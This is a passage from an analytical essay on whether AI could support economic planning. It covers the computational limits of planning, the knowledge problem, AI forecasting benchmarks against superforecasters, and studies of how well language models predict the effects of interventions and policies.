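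The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long this would take for a whole country. The best guarantee for the methods of the time was that the number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and commercial software could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously cut to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, n is 1,000 times larger and the time increases by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, from one second to roughly 1,000 years.

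Accepting a slightly worse plan would save little time, because the number of computing steps grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Computing only prices and letting firms respond to them is as hard as computing the plan. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi answered readers who pointed to a much faster method proposed by the planning advocate Paul Cockshott. That method adds up the resources needed for a given list of outputs, with one fixed way of making each product. It leaves out the choice of what to make and how, which is the main purpose of a plan.

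On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the old problem of finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Kalai (2026) lists it among several major advances in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Mathematicians already had methods whose worst-case running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. But the limit on the number of steps also grew with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints.

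The new result changes the theory of the computation more than the prospects for a planned economy. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years came from the number of goods and places, not the number of digits in the data, and a strongly polynomial method need not be faster on a large problem. Planners also already had the simplex method, which dates from the 1940s and remains one of the most widely used tools for supply-chain decisions. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," Huiberts told Quanta Magazine in *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

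Greater computing power makes a bigger difference. A machine a million times faster than Shalizi's would cut a 1,000-year computation to about nine hours. However, a data centre gets its speed from many processors working at once, and Shalizi warned that a problem in which everything depends on everything else is hard to divide among them. He described the difficulties as ones of scale, not principle, so this objection has weakened over time more than any other objection to planning.

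Faster computing does not improve the data or the goals. In the workshop, if a blanket is worth 1 instead of 4, the best plan is 35 coats and no blankets. The algorithm cannot determine which value is right, or whether the workshop has only the 120 metres of wool it reported or is under-reporting to get an easier target. The linear form is also a simplification, because some costs are fixed. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it is nearly empty, and problems with many such costs are generally much harder to solve.

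### Can AI gather the missing knowledge?

In *The AI Calculation Debate*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that AI will fail at some prediction problems because it lacks adequate data, as planners did. For example, he argues that no person or machine in 2005 could have predicted Taylor Swift's worldwide success. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), Sunstein also cites the Fragile Families Challenge and the question of whether two people will fall in love, which could depend on their childhoods and that morning's weather. He accepts that AI could give accurate probability ranges for some complex outcomes and sometimes forecast better than people.

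This is a good argument against a plan that requires foresight about particular people and events. It is a weaker defence of markets, because they did not predict these things either. A market economy can work without such foresight because many firms make different bets, and those whose products sell can expand. To do as well, a planner would need to find and correct its mistakes as quickly. The examples of pop stars and romance are little evidence of whether AI could do that.

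Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI favours centralisation. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as café managers in a chain. A manager who owns the café has a strong incentive to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, since this knowledge pays off even if relations with headquarters break down. In their version of Hayek's argument, if the manager cannot pass this knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, so the manager should own it. But if AI can record and transfer the knowledge, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the branches.

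With N similar managers, central ownership is sure to be better in this model if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get alone, and K is the number of branches whose information headquarters can handle. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to be about 6 if K is 20. If AI raises K to 100, a λ of just over 1.2 is enough.

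Companies began to centralise in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that a company can collect a great deal of local knowledge, but both companies planned inside a market. They bought supplies at prices that others had helped to set, soon found out whether customers would buy, and could judge success by profit. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have none of these ready-made.

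In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, Goldfarb questions whether this model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He adds that AI can also spread knowledge outwards, because a small restaurant could use it for the forecasting and stock control that only large chains could once afford. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on who has access to the best systems.

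Where work produces sales data, sensor readings or messages, current AI weakens the premise that local knowledge must stay local. It also weakens the claim that tacit skill cannot be transferred, since a model can learn from examples of expert work that the expert could not explain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that rare situations with little data are harder, but they expect this gap to shrink.

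Other knowledge comes from trading itself. An AI can guess what people would buy, but until someone offers them the product and they pay for it, the planner has only a causal forecast. A planner could run many small trials, as firms do, but it would have to let those trials compete with its own plan.

AI may even reduce the supply of local knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which people who study their own circumstances also add a little to what everyone knows. When AI gives them tailored advice, they study their circumstances less. Useful general knowledge could then gradually disappear, according to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). This effect is theoretical and has not yet been observed, but it would matter to a planner whose system learned from the people it advised.

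AI does not remove the incentive to deceive planners. An inspector could use AI to check a factory's reports against its electricity use, but the factory's manager could use AI to produce more convincing reports. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists getting truthful reports, preventing the gaming of targets and choosing goals among the serious problems of comprehensive AI planning.

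AI has helped least with deciding whose goals the plan should serve. It can estimate what each person wants, but people want different things, and someone has to decide how much each wish counts. Shalizi considers letting citizens vote. They could not study a plan with billions of entries, so they would vote on a summary, and whoever filled in the details would still be choosing between people's interests. A dictator would not need a vote but would have no real preferences about most of the entries.

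A planner can try to steer an economy without replacing its markets. Shalizi notes that central banks are planning bodies that set certain prices, and that such interventions probably need much less computation than a full plan. An AI system could likewise adjust a few prices or rules and monitor the results. It could do this without data on every product, but it would have to predict how people would respond to each change, and people could learn to anticipate its moves.

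## How well AI forecasts world events

Researchers cannot tell from theory how well anyone can foresee world events, so they score forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s, after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from experts and waited to see which came true. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock's 2005 book reported that the experts did barely better than chance. In a 2015 book, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described a small group of skilled forecasters, whom they called superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says that they beat rival research teams by 35 to 72 per cent in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It also says they were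 over 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts who had classified information, according to a copy of its track record on Longterm Wiki.

### How an AI forecasting system works

A language model has little information about events after its training data end, so a forecasting system has to supply it with recent news. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) describes an early system of this kind. The system turned the question into search queries, retrieved news articles, ranked them by relevance and summarised the best ones. The model then used reasoning to estimate a probability. The researchers also trained the model further on examples of its own reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the human crowd's.

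Newer systems have more stages. The Forecasting Research Institute outlines one of the best, from the company Cassi AI, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Asked whether dockworkers at a port will strike before March, for example, the system first breaks the question into sub-questions, such as when the contract expires and how earlier talks ended. It writes search queries for each, retrieves documents, and discards those that are out of date or irrelevant. Several models then make separate forecasts, perhaps 30, 35 and 55 per cent, and another model reads their reasoning and settles on one figure.

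Some systems add a statistical correction at the end. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes corrections for the habitual biases of language models. A common method is Platt scaling, which converts a raw forecast p into a corrected forecast q:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The developer chooses a and b to fit earlier questions with known answers. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89 per cent (8 to 1), which helps a system whose forecasts are usually too close to 50 per cent. If b is 0.5, the same forecast falls to 67 per cent. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that this method lowered AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

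The review estimates that a good set of search and aggregation tools improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In a survey of people who built forecasting bots for a Metaculus tournament, the prize-winners' bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with about 7 times for the others. This is a correlation, and the winners may have done better because they were better engineers.

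These systems are cheap compared with people. For his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system produced an estimate of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent depending on how she read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

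De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems can do research that people have no time to do. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that human judgement is partly a substitute for that research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. AI forecasters still misapply probability at times, rely too much on their own reasoning, and fail to read some web pages.

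### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data. An example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a coming 30-day period than its average over the past year. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties within four months. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement because they often concern events without close precedents.

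The test's public score, the Brier Index, is

100 × (1 − √B),

where B is the Brier score after an adjustment for how hard the questions were. When Harford wrote, in autumn 2026, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. Someone who put 68.9 per cent on the correct answer every time would also score 68.9, so even the best forecasters remain a long way from certainty.

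AI appears to have caught up with superforecasters quickly. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). From the trend, they projected parity in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In April the superforecasters had still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

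The institute tested whether the remaining overall differences could be due to chance. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it either, because the test could easily miss a small real difference.

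A bigger weakness is that the human scores are old. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the public data, notes that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on a single day in July 2024. Current AI systems answer entirely different questions. To compare the two groups, ForecastBench estimates how difficult each question is. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. For a dataset question, it estimates difficulty statistically from how other forecasters did. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been resolved, yet these count for half of their overall score.

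Published scores from the same day are comparable, but comparing scores across months can also mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. The newer questions in the pool were harder, and the formula lowered everyone's score as a result.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and no results appear to have come out by early December.

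### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs the FutureEval tournaments, which avoid the problem of an old baseline. A team of ten "Pros", chosen for their records on the site, answers the same live questions as a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones does not affect the choice. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with each other. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, which answered in the last 90 minutes and so may have had slightly fresher news.

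For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened).

If an event happens after the bots gave it 70 per cent and the Pros 80 per cent, the bots score −13.4. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. These are the average scores in each season that included a comparison, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

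| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability 18 per cent lower than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is less than 1 per cent. The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons, but in summer 2026 the p-value was 0.935, so the data give no reason to think either team was better. The uncertainty is still considerable. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, which is consistent with a modest human lead or a smaller AI one.

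The result applies to a selected team of bots. All 274 bots combined scored −12.08 in summer, far worse than the best ten. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots forecast about fifty questions each season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15 per cent. A bot then won, the first AI victory in the contest, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins. Only two of the ten best people in spring were in the top ten again midway through the summer Cup. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match, but by late August bots held five of the top ten places, which is harder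 to attribute to one lucky entry.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes that AI has caught up. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections identify real gaps in the evidence. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, objects that ForecastBench measured superforecasters working largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the company cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. FutureEval partly addresses this objection, because its Pros can talk to each other and their forecasts are combined into one. But it scores a single forecast when the question closes, so it does not test who would do better at following a crisis for months.

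The company also argues that many questions reward looking things up. Even some market questions do, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Decision-makers more often ask about unfamiliar situations with little data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which superforecasters made the same complaint. It partly applies to FutureEval too, since typical questions there include how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. An AI's ability to find and process data is still an advantage wherever data exist, but the results carry over less well to questions such as what a secretive government will do next.

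Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and the model submitted the price unchanged for 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues, who found this, said it revealed little about the model's underlying ability.

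Dominus tested the objection on 527 entries. Submitting every market price as shown would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions, and 442 entries did significantly worse. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Both beat the market (p = 0.004 and 0.017), but neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. If so, copying cannot explain Cassi's result, since a perfect copy would only match the market. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

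*AIA Forecaster* provides separate evidence that AI forecasts are not just copied from market prices. Bridgewater's system did worse than market prices on a set of heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, which copied prices could not have done.

Most ordinary models, however, depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench's own test models, which have no tools for finding news, score 68.1 on market questions when given the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than an uninformed guess. A planner would often need forecasts about matters nobody is betting on, where there is no market price to use.

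Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions from November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanation for one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters were 100 per cent sure of it, while the market was in the low 90s. People can therefore depart from the market and be right, but in that case doing so improved their score very little. When an event happens, a forecast of 92 per cent has a Brier score of 0.0064, against 0 for a forecast of 100 per cent.

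The hardest objection to answer is that AI forecasts have mostly been tested over short periods. FutureEval's questions are resolved within a few months, and most of ForecastBench's longer-range questions are still open. The best AI systems are too new to have a record over five or ten years. Alexander asked two of them how likely it was that the US and China would agree a treaty to slow AI development, enforced by monitoring data centres, and they gave probabilities of 1 and 2.2 per cent. He supports such a treaty and decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at, though he admitted that this looked like a convenient excuse. Neither he nor the systems' makers have the long-range results needed to check his judgment.

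### Can AI go beyond the human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the minimum possible error in geopolitical forecasting, so they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at it, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They would expect parity, but so would their critics for a while, because a steadily improving system has to pass through the human level. Alexander proposes watching whether AI forecasts level off near the best people, which would support the prediction, or continue to improve, which would refute it. He thinks the answer will be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

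A fair test would compare AI with teams of human forecasters on geopolitical questions, with both sides forecasting before the outcomes were known. A rising score on a general leaderboard would not be enough, because an AI could pull ahead on share prices and sports without improving on elections and wars. Tests on past events can also leak the answer, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this risk as its reason for doubting several earlier claims of superforecaster-level AI. For example, *AIA Forecaster* bases its claim of parity on ForecastBench on questions that had already been resolved, and its developers found leaked information in 1.65 per cent of search results.

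The test would also need many questions. In the spring FutureEval comparison, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions, 13 times as many. A lead as large as the Pros had in 2025 could be detected with far fewer. Someone would have to decide beforehand how large a lead is "meaningful", or each side could claim victory afterwards.

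People's use of AI will complicate the comparison. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. If the human team relies on the best AI systems, its success is weak evidence of what trained people can do with simple tools.

Some evidence already suggests that the best available forecasts have not reached the lowest achievable error. Adding forecasts from Bridgewater's system to market prices improved on the prices alone, so the prices must have contained some avoidable error. Those questions covered many subjects, however, and there may be less room for improvement in geopolitics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) collects forecasts of political events from experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems. It could eventually provide a more direct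 test, but the main expert comparison covers only six events, and the forecasters did not all answer on the same dates.

### Forecasting war

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS, a specialised system that uses past violence and other data to forecast deaths in armed conflict. Each month it produces forecasts for up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for smaller areas within them. It applies statistical models to the same kinds of data every month, unlike a language model searching the news.

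A conflict forecasting system has to beat a simple baseline, the assumption that next month will resemble this one. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war. The next month, one of the wars ends and one of the peaceful countries goes to war. Predicting no change is right for 98 of the 100 countries, but it misses the new war, for which a warning would have been most valuable. Comparing a system with the baseline is therefore most informative in places where the level of violence changes.

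ForecastBench includes questions about violence, such as riots in the Philippines and fighting between India and Pakistan. But its overall score combines these with questions about share prices and swimming records, so an AI system that matches human forecasters on the whole test may not match them on questions about war.

The spring 2026 Metaculus Cup included the question "Will the US attack Iran?", and the two countries went to war that year. Preseen's third place in the Cup is weak evidence that it predicted the war, because the ranking adds up scores from about fifty questions. Even an excellent score on that one question would prove little, because a forecaster who predicts every war would also score well when one broke out. Only false alarms on other questions would show that the forecaster always predicts war.

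### Why good forecasters underestimated AI

Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which gives the superforecasters' forecast a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Across several such questions from the tournament, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

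Forecasters continued to fail as they gained experience. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this among their failures. In a report published that February, superforecasters expected AI to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. AI had roughly matched that score by July.

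According to Alexander, leading forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and techniques that work well in other fields seem not to work for AI. He cites a long list of other failures compiled by the writer Ben Todd.

Chance alone is a poor explanation, because most of the errors were in the same direction and, in the 2022 tournament, experts made smaller errors than superforecasters. But a long list of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasts about mathematics, programming and other skills all go wrong together if AI improves faster than expected. They are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of separate ones. Alexander reports that some experts do not think there is a special problem to explain.

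A likely cause is the habit of starting from base rates and expecting the status quo to continue. Forecasters who do this usually score well because most things change slowly, but the habit fails when a field is changing quickly and past years are a poor guide. Combining many forecasts does not help if all the forecasters share the habit. AI forecasters can acquire it from their makers. Metaculus, for example, instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Alexander counts the best AI forecasters among those who have underestimated AI.

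## Whether models can predict the effect of an intervention

A planner choosing between actions needs causal forecasts, which are hard to score because the planner sees only the outcome of the action chosen. If a central bank cuts interest rates and unemployment falls, nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without the cut.

Randomised experiments are the main exception. Suppose a city sends a reminder to a random half of the 10,000 households that owe it tax. Chance alone decides who gets a reminder, so a large difference in payment between the two halves must come from the reminder. But such experiments work only for actions that a planner can apply separately to many people or places. They can't measure the effect of who wins a national election, because nobody can repeat the election many times and assign the winners at random.

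Alexander uses an American election to show how a conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats, who are out of power, and would probably last into 2027.

The distortion can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the economy has a 40 per cent chance of being weak in 2026, and the Democrats have an 80 per cent chance of winning if it is weak and a 30 per cent chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, an economy that is weak in 2026 has a 70 per cent chance of being weak in 2027, and one that is strong has a 20 per cent chance, so the election result has no effect on the economy. Yet the chance of a weak economy in 2027 is 52 per cent if the Democrats win and 28 per cent if the Republicans do.

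The correction, as with the port negotiations, is to forecast separately for each state of the 2026 economy, z, and then average using the overall probability of each state:

chance if the planner acts = Σ P(outcome | action, z) × P(z).

Here it gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40 per cent, for either winner. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that AI could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through, but an AI system could do it for only somewhat more money. At least one company tries something similar, but according to Alexander there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the list of variables leaves out an important common cause or includes something that the action itself changes. For example, holding business confidence after the election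 constant would hide any effect that the winner had through confidence.

The method also needs good conditional forecasts. The institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, as if they did not fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at this task but expected it to improve gradually.

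### Tests in worlds that can run again

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of having only one timeline by using simulated worlds that can be replayed. They test the same 24 models on three simulators. The first is an open-source version of the game SimCity, in which 15 cities develop for up to ten game years with no mayor. The second is the strategy game Freeciv, in which five computer-run civilisations compete for up to 150 turns from a saved point in the game. The third simulates an epidemic.

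The researchers compared the models with simple methods that need no AI:

| Task | Simple method | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| City, events neither very likely nor very unlikely | Base rate | 17 of 24 |
| City, rare events | Base rate | 16 of 24 |
| Strategy game, events neither very likely nor very unlikely | Base rate | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game, rare events | Base rate | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game, after learning a new fact | Base rate, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
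| Epidemic without vaccination | Standard epidemic equations | 7 of 24 |
| Epidemic with vaccination | Forecast that ignores the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

The models overestimated the probability of rare events in the city simulator by so much that a constant forecast of 5 per cent would have beaten all of them, though a forecaster would have to know beforehand that the events were rare. Errors of this size would lead a planner to waste money. Suppose a flood would cost £20 million and a £1 million barrier would prevent it. If the true risk is 1.5 per cent, the expected loss is £300,000 and the barrier is not worth building, but a planner given an estimate of 15 per cent would calculate an expected loss of £3 million and build it.

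In the strategy game, the models' forecasts for events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the report they read covered one game up to turn 60, before most of the conquests, while the base rate came from the outcomes of other games.

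Lee and colleagues then told the models one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as one civilisation losing three cities, and asked for new forecasts. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. For example, if a fact lowers the true probability from 60 to 50 per cent and a model lowers its forecast from 60 to 30, the new forecast is 20 points too low, whereas the old one would have been only 10 points too high.

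Poor starting forecasts caused more error than poor updates. After learning the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119 against the true probabilities. A forecaster who started with the true initial probability and ignored the fact would have had an error of 0.015.

### Predicting the effect of a vaccine

Only the epidemic questions involved an intervention, a vaccination campaign on day 21. The vaccine cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95 per cent. The four simulated epidemics differed in how contagious the disease was. The models were given a report on the first 20 days and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60, with and without the vaccine.

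The standard epidemic equations, known as the SIR model, divide people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). With a population of N,

new infections per day = βSI/N, and recoveries per day = γI.

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. In one of the worlds, a person has six contacts a day, each with a 4 per cent chance of passing on the disease, and stays infectious for ten days on average. So β is 0.24, γ is 0.1, and one case leads to 2.4 others at the start. By day 20, 1,129 of the 5,000 people have caught the disease, and each new case leads to about 1.86 others because fewer people are still susceptible. Vaccinating a share c of the population multiplies this number by 1 − 0.95c. With 25 per cent coverage it falls to 1.42 and the epidemic keeps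 growing, with 50 per cent it falls to 0.98 and the epidemic roughly levels off, and with 90 per cent it falls to 0.27 and the epidemic collapses.

The models' errors were largest at 25 per cent vaccine coverage and smallest at 90 per cent, probably in part because a collapsing epidemic leaves few infections to get wrong. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but doing so requires little more than knowing that vaccines reduce infections.

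Lee and colleagues also point out that the scores do not isolate the vaccine's effect. Suppose that 1,000 people would fall ill without the vaccine and 500 with it. A model that predicts 2,000 without it and 500 with it gets a perfect score on the vaccination question, even though its predictions imply that the vaccine prevents 1,500 infections instead of 500. A planner deciding whether to pay for the vaccine needs to know the number prevented.

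Without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models beat the SIR equations, which used only the information in the report, so most of the models could have forecast better from the same text. But the models had to answer directly from a written prompt. An AI agent that can write and run programs could solve these equations quickly, so the result probably understates what current systems could do with ordinary tools.

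One error found in the simulated worlds also occurs with real data. In the strategy game, the models set the upper ends of their long-range forecasts too low. The researchers repeated the exercise with measles records from American states, for seasons starting between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75 per cent levels 82 per cent of the time, a larger error than in the game. This supports using simulated worlds to find forecasting errors, but it does not show that skill at predicting the effect of a simulated vaccine carries over to a real one.

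The researchers mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings. When they raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 strategy-game questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. More capable models generally scored higher across the whole test, so newer ones would probably do better. The limitations of the artificial worlds are harder to remove. These worlds are simpler than real societies, the models' training data probably included material about the simulators, and nobody in the simulated epidemic refuses the vaccine or changes their behaviour after hearing a forecast.

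### Policies with known results

Economists have measured the effects of some real policies, often by comparing places that adopted a policy with similar places that did not. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four language models on 40 of these cases. Each model answered every case ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 8,000 answers.

The overall accuracy of 79.6 per cent is misleading. On 14 of the cases, the models only had to accept or reject a suggested effect, and they were right 98.7 per cent of the time. But the correct answer was "no" in at least 13 of these cases, so always saying no would have scored at least 93 per cent. On the other 26, the models had to say whether the policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference. They were right 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.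 Accuracy on these 26 cases ranged from 51.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, both from OpenAI.

In one of the hardest cases, nurseries began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra care. The models got this right only 39 per cent of the time, although the study is famous. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer hardly helped, because a model tended to make the same mistake each time.

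The wording of the question had a large effect on accuracy. Asking models to list how a policy might work and what else might explain the result raised accuracy on the harder format from 72 to 94 per cent. Mentioning a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect lowered it to 34 per cent. If an official shares a hunch with an AI adviser, the adviser may therefore simply repeat it.

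He argues that models do badly when a result is counter-intuitive. The evidence for this is mixed, because on the harder format the models did about as well on counter-intuitive cases (69 per cent) as on obvious ones (68.2 per cent). A more basic problem is that all the studies were prominent enough for the models to have read about them, so the test cannot distinguish predicting a policy's effect from remembering it.

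*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts about less famous policies. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach fact-checking notes to posts. Between 2023 and 2025 it announced five sets of changes to the scheme, one of which paid users 5 to 50 yuan for each approved note. Four AI models and 12 people read about each change, looked at earlier data, and forecast whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. The researchers counted a rise or fall only if the measure was more than 20 per cent above or below what a statistical model had projected from the earlier data.

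| Forecaster | Correct answers on 40 questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 51.7% |
| People (average of 12) | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 39.2% |

GPT-6 Astra got about seven more of the 40 questions right than the average person, and all 40 concern the same five events, so this is suggestive evidence at best. Its training data may also have included reports of what happened next. The correct answers don't isolate the effect of the policies, because something else may have changed activity on Weibo at the same time. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the policies caused the changes.

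Predicting the timing proved much harder. The researchers had the language models set the parameters of a simulation of Weibo's users, fitted it to data from the first 10 or 30 days after each change, and ran it forward. Correlations between simulated and real daily activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, so the simulations missed most of the peaks and reversals. The simulation's design, rather than the language models, may explain some of the error. But the simulation would still be little help to a planner deciding how many reviewers to hire next week.

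### Language models as stand-ins for people

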